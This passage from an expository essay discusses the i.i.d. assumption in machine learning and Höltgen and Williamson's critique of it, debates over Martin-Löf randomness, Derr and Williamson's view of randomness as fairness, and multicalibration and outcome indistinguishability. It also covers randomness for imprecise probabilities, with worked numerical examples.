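The first and last of these are drawbacks of assuming nothing. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) make the same point about regret and defensive forecasting in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions…*. They write that without some assumption about the future, nobody can say how good predictions will be in absolute terms.

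### The case against a true distribution

Höltgen and Williamson nevertheless reject the usual assumption, at least for predictions about people, arguing that there is no true distribution behind data from social settings. They accept that a distribution can be a useful idealisation for roulette wheels and pseudorandom number generators, which are very stable.

One argument against assuming a true distribution uses the example of a lender with millions of records. Suppose that only three people in the records share a certain combination of high income and other favourable attributes, and that two of them defaulted. If the records are the true distribution, the probability of default for such people is 2/3. No sensible lender would use that number, because one or two more cases could change it substantially. If the true distribution is something else, somebody has to say which people and which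 years it covers, and that choice changes the probabilities.

Höltgen and Williamson tested how much the choice of years matters, using census survey data on incomes in the four largest American states. They trained one model on data from 2017 and another on data from 2014 to 2017, then compared their predictions for people in 2018. The two models were about equally accurate, but for about 10% of the people, well-tuned models disagreed by at least 10%. Under the i.i.d. assumption, such disagreement is an error that more data would remove, but Höltgen and Williamson think there may be no right answer for the models to approach.

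They also show that learning theory can do without the distribution. Imagine an urn that contains everyone of interest, from which we draw l people for training and leave k, with k at least as large as l. Let h be the VC dimension of the set of prediction rules under consideration, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3. Then the share of possible draws in which some rule's error on the remaining people differs from its error on the training set by more than ε is less than

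9 · (2l)ʰ/h! · e^(−ε²l/4).

For straight lines and 100,000 training examples, the errors differ by more than four percentage points in at most about 5% of the draws. This is a counting result and involves no probability.

The theorem is sound, but it shows only that most draws are representative, and we still have to believe that ours is one of them. A shuffle gives a good reason to believe this. If the training set is the past and the remaining people are the future, nobody shuffled them, and the drop from 90% to 75% for network traffic shows what can happen. Höltgen and Williamson recognise that users need a reason to think the future will resemble the data. They argue that people can overlook this question when they talk about a true distribution, but have to ask it when they talk about a definite population.

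Höltgen and Williamson also worry about how institutions use the idea. Austria's employment service defended a model for allocating job training by claiming that its predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market". If no such chances exist, the service would have to justify its choice of data and attributes instead. This argument is strongest where rival models with nearly equal accuracy give one person very different scores. They cite work on credit, rearrest and medical data in which the discrepancies reached 20 to 40 percentage points.

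The usual defence is that the i.i.d. model is only a starting point. Criticism of it goes back to the beginnings of probability theory, when Leibniz objected to Jacob Bernoulli that the world is in constant flux and that probabilities change. Vovk agrees that the assumption is very limited, but he thinks it could still be fundamental if more realistic cases somehow reduce to it. He writes that his views have drifted over the years and that he is still uncertain.

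Some successful extensions to dependent data support this defence. According to *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), theorists commonly replace independence with mixing, the assumption that the dependence between observations fades as the distance between them grows, and derive bounds like those for i.i.d. data. Consider a source of bits that repeats its last bit with probability 0.9. The average of many such bits has about nine times the variance of the average of as many independent bits, so 10,000 of them are worth about 1,100 independent ones. The margin of 1.4 points grows to about 4, which is still useful. These extensions usually still require the source itself to stay the same, so they help with clusters and repetition but not with changing conditions.

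### Technical reasons and habit

The technical reasons are enough to explain why the algorithmic definitions play such a small part in machine learning. If no algorithm can compute a measure, and it includes an unknown factor that could be as large as 2¹⁰⁰, it cannot be as useful as a margin of 1.4 points.

Exchangeability, regret and betting all give numbers that a computer can calculate. However, regret and betting need feedback or prices, and many applications have neither. Exchangeability needs nothing extra, but replacing the i.i.d. assumption with it often changes only the wording of a paper and leaves the program the same. A shuffled test set gives the same margin of error under both assumptions, so researchers have little to gain by being more careful.

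The remaining reason is probably habit. Höltgen and Williamson note that students have to learn probability theory because nearly all theoretical work in machine learning uses it. *Lecture notes* (2026) for a course on the theory of neural networks call the i.i.d. assumption "reasonable" and say that it simply means working with clean, well-curated data. Cleaning can remove a repeated example or a stray picture of a toad from a set of cats and dogs, but next year's data may still differ from this year's.

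The way the field judges new methods also encourages the i.i.d. assumption. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is to split the data into training and test sets and let people compete on the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best previous score on a benchmark as the main way to justify a new algorithm. A random split suits this system because it is easy to make and gives everyone the same target.

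Dominitz and Manski (2024) want to replace this practice with statistical decision theory. Researchers would have to evaluate a method over all the populations that might have produced the training data and all those it might have to predict, including ones where the future does not look like the past. This requires weaker assumptions about the future but much more work than randomly splitting a dataset.

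Nobody seems to have directly studied how much of the i.i.d. model's popularity is due to habit, so any answer is conjecture. The best evidence comes from dated data. Testing on later data needs no new theory and hardly any extra work, so researchers with dated data would have abandoned random splits if only technical obstacles had kept them in use. But random splits were still the convention for encrypted traffic in 2026. They also produce higher scores, so the only researcher to abandon them will seem to have a worse method than everyone else.

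## Is there one right definition of randomness?

Specialists in algorithmic randomness have largely settled on Martin-Löf's definition and have an argument for it, whereas machine learning may have settled on the i.i.d. model partly out of habit. The claim that Martin-Löf randomness is exactly what people mean by a random infinite sequence is called the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis. Nobody can prove it, because what people mean by "random" is an informal idea, but mathematical results can make it more or less believable.

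### The case for Martin-Löf's definition

The thesis is modeled on the Church–Turing thesis. In the 1930s Church and Turing each proposed an exact definition of what an algorithm can compute. The two definitions look very different, but they cover the same functions, as do the serious proposals since. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions capture the informal idea of what an algorithm can compute. Hardly any mathematician doubts it, although it is not a theorem either.

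Delahaye (1991), in *Le concept de suite aléatoire et la thèse de Church*, works out the parallel between randomness and Church's thesis. His most important argument is that definitions based on different ideas (tests, compression and betting) identify the same sequences as random, which is why Tadaki calls the concept robust. Delahaye also argues from clear examples and counterexamples, the definition's usefulness, and its survival against rivals. He thought at the time that mathematicians had probably accepted it for good.

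He points out one difference from the theory of computation, which had only one thesis. Several proposed definitions of randomness failed. Collectives in Church's sense include Ville's biased sequences, and no sequence meets Kolmogorov's condition unless programs are prefix-free. A simpler definition, that a sequence is random if no algorithm can produce it, fails too. If we toss a coin forever and write down each result twice, as in 11000011…, then with probability 1 no algorithm can produce the sequence, but a gambler can double her money on every second term.

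### Too strong, too weak

Schnorr thought Martin-Löf's definition was too strong because it takes into account bets that, in general, nobody could place. Liu and Meng strengthened his case by showing that the definition excludes some sequences that no Kolmogorov–Loveland gambler can beat.

Miller and Nies mention the opposite worry, that Martin-Löf random sequences are not "really" random. An algorithm can approximate Ω from below, which is odd for a random number. It is also odd that every sequence, even the complete list of which programs stop, can be computed from some Martin-Löf random sequence. Both oddities disappear if the tests may look up which programs stop. This gives a stronger notion, 2-randomness, which excludes Ω, and there are even stronger ones.

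The philosopher Christopher Porter rejects the search for a definition that captures the intuitive concept of randomness. In *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness* (2021), he argues that agreement between differently motivated definitions is no evidence that they capture it. Schnorr randomness makes this a serious objection because, like Martin-Löf randomness, it has equivalent definitions by tests, betting and compression. (The compression definition allows only prefix-free languages whose halting probability is computable.) If agreement were enough to prove a definition right, both notions would be right, even though they differ.

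In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), Porter instead proposes judging a definition by whether it captures a notion of "almost everywhere typicality". Many classical theorems hold at almost every point, and we can ask exactly how random a point must be for a given theorem to hold there. For example, Henri Lebesgue proved that a function that never decreases has a definite slope at almost every number between 0 and 1. A number in this range is computably random, meaning that its binary digits form a computably random sequence, exactly when every computable function of this kind has a definite slope there.

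The connection comes from betting. For a string x, let m(x) be the function's average slope over the interval of numbers whose binary digits begin with x. The average slope over an interval is the mean of the average slopes over its two halves, so m is a martingale, and a gambler whose capital is m(x) after seeing x gets infinitely rich where the function becomes infinitely steep.

Lebesgue's theorem also covers functions that go down as well as up, as long as their total movement is finite. An algorithm can in general only approximate that total from below, and the theorem holds at exactly the Martin-Löf random numbers. Computable randomness is therefore the right notion for functions that never decrease, and Martin-Löf randomness is the right one for this larger class. I.i.d. coin tosses are random in both senses with probability 1, so they give no reason to prefer either.

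Martin-Löf's definition still has a strong claim to be the right way to identify the sequences that pass every test whose failures an algorithm can eventually recognise. But the intuitive idea of randomness does not determine that these are the right tests to use. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) treats Martin-Löf's definition as the default but notes that randomness depends on the observer's power. It leaves open whether every useful class of computations has a corresponding useful notion of randomness.

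### Choosing the rules to suit the problem

Von Mises wanted people to choose the selection rules for each problem in advance. Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, revive this idea as relative randomness. They argue that randomness in statistics is a modelling assumption, so it should suit the problem, and they see no reason why computability should always determine which patterns count. People must choose the rules before seeing the data, because for any given sequence it is easy to find rules that leave its frequencies unchanged.

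They contrast this idea with the i.i.d. model using the example of a penguin colony in which some penguins have flu. Numbering the penguins gives one sequence of zeros and ones for flu and another for sex. Horizontal randomness is a relation between such sequences. Flu is random relative to sex if it is as common among the females as in the whole colony. Vertical randomness treats each penguin's recorded value as a single outcome of that penguin's own random variable. The i.i.d. model is of this second kind and does not involve sex.

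Neither i.i.d. randomness nor randomness relative to a feature implies the other. Suppose that penguins catch flu from their neighbours and that males and females run the same risk. The cases come in clusters, so they are not independent, but flu is random relative to sex. Now suppose that each penguin's sex is decided by a fair coin toss, and that each catches flu independently of the others, with probability 30% for a female and 10% for a male. Taken alone, the flu values are i.i.d., with a 20% chance of flu, but they are not random relative to sex.

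In the i.i.d. model, the choice of what to record plays much the same role as the choice of rules. For example, someone who records sex and flu together as one observation will easily find the dependence between them. Derr and Williamson are therefore not quite fair to the model when they call it absolute because its definition mentions no rules. People can, however, use the model without noticing that they have chosen what to record.

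### Randomness as fairness

The same comparison applies to people. Suppose that a lender writes 1 for each applicant it approves and 0 for each it refuses, and that the frequency of approvals converges to p. Describe a group by another sequence, with a 1 for each member. Derr and Williamson call the decisions fair to a set of groups if, for every group in the set,

(approved members among the first n applicants) / (members among the first n applicants) → p as n → ∞.

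This is von Mises's randomness axiom with groups as the selection rules. It follows immediately from the definitions that the decisions are fair to a set of groups exactly when they are random relative to those groups.

Three common fairness criteria fit this definition, depending on which list the groups select from:

- Independence uses the list of all decisions. Approvals must be equally frequent in every group.
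- Separation uses the decisions on people who would repay and, separately, on people who would not. Among those who would repay, for example, approvals must be equally frequent in every group.
- Sufficiency uses the outcomes of the people the lender approved and, separately, of those it refused. Among those it approved, for example, repayment must be equally frequent in every group.

A version of Kamke's objection applies here. The lender's decisions cannot be fair to every group unless it treats practically everyone alike, because the people it refused are themselves a group. Somebody must therefore choose which groups matter. Derr and Williamson conclude that a definition of randomness also involves an ethical choice, and that there is "no universal 'right' choice possible".

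Martin-Löf randomness is a stronger condition than fairness to all computable groups. A Martin-Löf random sequence keeps its frequencies under every computable selection rule, including rules whose programs may run forever on some inputs, but some sequences that keep their frequencies under all these rules are not Martin-Löf random. Derr and Williamson are therefore wrong to write that accepting Martin-Löf randomness means fixing the selection rules as the computable ones, though they acknowledge the difference in an appendix to their 2022 preprint. The difference has little to do with fairness. For example, a lender whose running total of approvals never falls below its running total of refusals may fail a Martin-Löf test without wronging any group.

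A bigger problem is that real groups need not be computable. Suppose each applicant's sex is like a fair coin toss, and the lender approves all the men and none of the women. With probability 1, its decisions are Martin-Löf random, even though they discriminate completely by sex. To exclude this case, we would have to require the decisions to be random even for algorithms that can look up every applicant's sex. This example supports Derr and Williamson's main point, because computability does not pick out the groups that people care about.

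Derr and Williamson's slogan, "Randomness is fairness. Fairness is randomness", is stronger than the proposition. They acknowledge that some fairness criteria are not about statistical independence. One, from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, requires a lender to treat similar people similarly. A lender that approves the best-qualified half of the men and a random half of the women satisfies Independence but rejects many well-qualified women. The definition also concerns limits, so no finite list of decisions can violate it, and they leave approximate versions to future work.

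The ethical conclusion doesn't apply to every use of randomness. Someone testing a random number generator also has to choose what to look for, but can usually do so on technical grounds.

### Multicalibration

Computer scientists already have an approximate version of a closely related idea. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection G. The groups may overlap. The forecaster may give different groups different forecasts, but must be right on average about each group at each forecast value. The multicalibration error is

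the maximum over g in G of the sum over v of |E[g(X) · 1ᵥ · (v − Y)]|.

Here X describes a person, g(X) is 1 if that person belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, 1ᵥ is 1 if the forecast is v and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a hospital predicts a 20% risk of an illness for every patient. Half the patients are under 60, and 10% of them fall ill, while 30% of the older half do. The forecasts are calibrated overall, but the error for the older group, weighted by its share of patients, is 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.3| = 0.05. In von Mises's terms, a rule that selects the older patients changes the frequency. If the multicalibration error is 0, patients with the same forecast fall ill equally often in every group, so the forecasts also satisfy Sufficiency.

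*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how many i.i.d. examples this takes. If G is finite, about ε⁻³ · log|G| examples, up to further logarithmic factors, are enough for an algorithm to find possibly randomised forecasts with an error of at most ε, with constant probability. For some collections of groups, no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer than ε⁻³ examples. The table ignores constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the number of examples grows.

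| Error ε | Calibration without groups, ε⁻² | Multicalibration, ε⁻³ | Multicalibration with the 2018 algorithm, ε⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 trillion |

Calibration without groups takes few examples because a forecaster can estimate the overall frequency and announce it every time. The proof that multicalibration needs more uses roughly 1/ε types of people, whose probabilities rise in small steps from one type to the next. Calibration on a small collection of groups requires the forecaster to estimate each of these probabilities to within about ε. Each estimate takes about 1/ε² examples, so all of them together take about 1/ε³.

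If the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks, the extra difficulty disappears. For example, three groups divide the population into at most eight cells, so the forecaster can estimate the frequency in each cell.

The i.i.d. assumption helps surprisingly little with calibration across groups. A forecaster facing an adversary needs about ε⁻³ rounds to reach error ε, the same exponent as for i.i.d. data. Without groups, calibration is harder against an adversary than on i.i.d. data.

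The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups in G. If G contains a group for every program shorter than 1,000 bits, the natural logarithm of that number is at most about 693, so the data requirement rises by a factor of a few hundred. A forecaster with enough data could therefore satisfy something close to a universal collection of tests, without anyone choosing the groups. But no computer could check 2^1,000 groups one by one, so in practice somebody still has to choose which ones to include.

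Forecasting several quantities that build on one another, as a variance builds on a mean, takes more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds that an error of ε requires about ε⁻⁴ samples for its two-level examples and ε⁻⁵ for its three-level example. At an error of 0.05, that is 160,000 and 3.2 million samples, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

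### Outcomes that no test can tell apart

In 2021 Dwork and colleagues proposed a criterion modelled on pseudorandomness, which they called outcome indistinguishability. Take a person X with real outcome Y. Then produce an artificial outcome Y′ by tossing a coin whose probability of a 1 is the forecast for X. Each test A in a chosen class looks at a person and an outcome, and accepts or rejects. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) states the basic definition, which is that the forecasts are outcome indistinguishable up to ε if, for every A in the class,

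|P(A accepts (X, Y)) − P(A accepts (X, Y′))| ≤ ε.

In the hospital example, let A accept if the patient is older and falls ill. It accepts real outcomes with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and artificial ones with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The hospital's forecasts therefore fail for any ε below 0.05.

The basic tests can miss errors that cancel out within a group. If a hospital's forecasts are too high for half of the older patients and too low for the other half, the group's average forecast may still be right. Dwork and colleagues therefore define stronger versions, in which the tests are also given the forecast, or even the forecasting program. Giving the tests the forecast leads to a condition essentially equivalent to multicalibration.

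Researchers can train a test instead of writing it by hand. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* trains one on data held back from the classifier, then uses it to check whether real labels look different from labels drawn from the classifier's probabilities. This is similar to using past data to choose a gambler, who then bets on new data. If she fails to win, the classifier may still have faults that a different gambler would find.

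*Defensive Generation* (2026) uses the criterion to build models. It extends defensive forecasting from single probabilities to models that generate outcomes with many categories or outcomes made up of several numbers. Over T rounds, the total advantage of any test in the class grows only like √T, which is the best possible rate, so the average advantage shrinks like 1/√T. The method is computationally efficient. The motivating idea is that a model is in effect the real source of the data if no computation can tell them apart, but the guarantee covers only the chosen class of tests and the rounds already played.

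### Good forecasts and random outcomes

Derr and Williamson's *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity* (2024) connects these criteria through a game between a forecaster, a gambler and nature. The outcomes are random relative to the forecasts exactly when the forecasts are good for the outcomes, because both statements mean that no gambler in a certain class can profit. Depending on how the gambler is restricted, her winnings measure calibration or regret.

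A forecaster's regret relative to a rival equals the total winnings of a gambler who receives the forecaster's error minus the rival's each day. Suppose the forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day, the rival would have said 50%, and each forecast is measured by its squared error. The gambler receives 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 if it rains and 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16 if it doesn't. If the true chance of rain is 30%, she loses 0.04 a day on average, so the forecaster should be willing to accept the bet. If it rains on half of all days, she gains 0.04 a day on average.

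### Randomness for imprecise probabilities

All of these definitions compare outcomes with exact probabilities. In *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2022), Gert de Cooman and Jasper De Bock allow a forecast to be an interval [a, b]. Tickets pay $1 if the event happens, and the gambler can buy them only at the higher price b and sell them only at the lower price a. A sequence is random for the interval if no gambler in a given class can get infinitely rich from such bets. Every sequence is random for [0, 1], because nobody can profit by buying at $1 or selling for $0. According to Derr and Williamson, de Cooman and De Bock also express Martin-Löf and Schnorr randomness in this way.

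If a coin lands heads with probability 40% on odd-numbered tosses and 60% on even-numbered ones, its results aren't random for any single probability of heads. If the price of a ticket that pays 1 on heads is below 0.6, the gambler can profit by buying tickets on the even tosses, and if it is above 0.4, she can profit by selling them on the odd tosses. Every price meets at least one of these conditions. The results are random for the interval [0.4, 0.6], where she buys at 0.6 and sells at 0.4, because every bet is then fair or unfavourable to her, while any narrower interval would let her profit.

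In this example the imprecision comes from requiring the same forecast for every toss. A forecaster who alternated between 40% and 60% could give exact probabilities, and the results would be random relative to them. However, De Cooman and De Bock prove that some sequences are random for a constant interval but not for any more precise computable forecasts.
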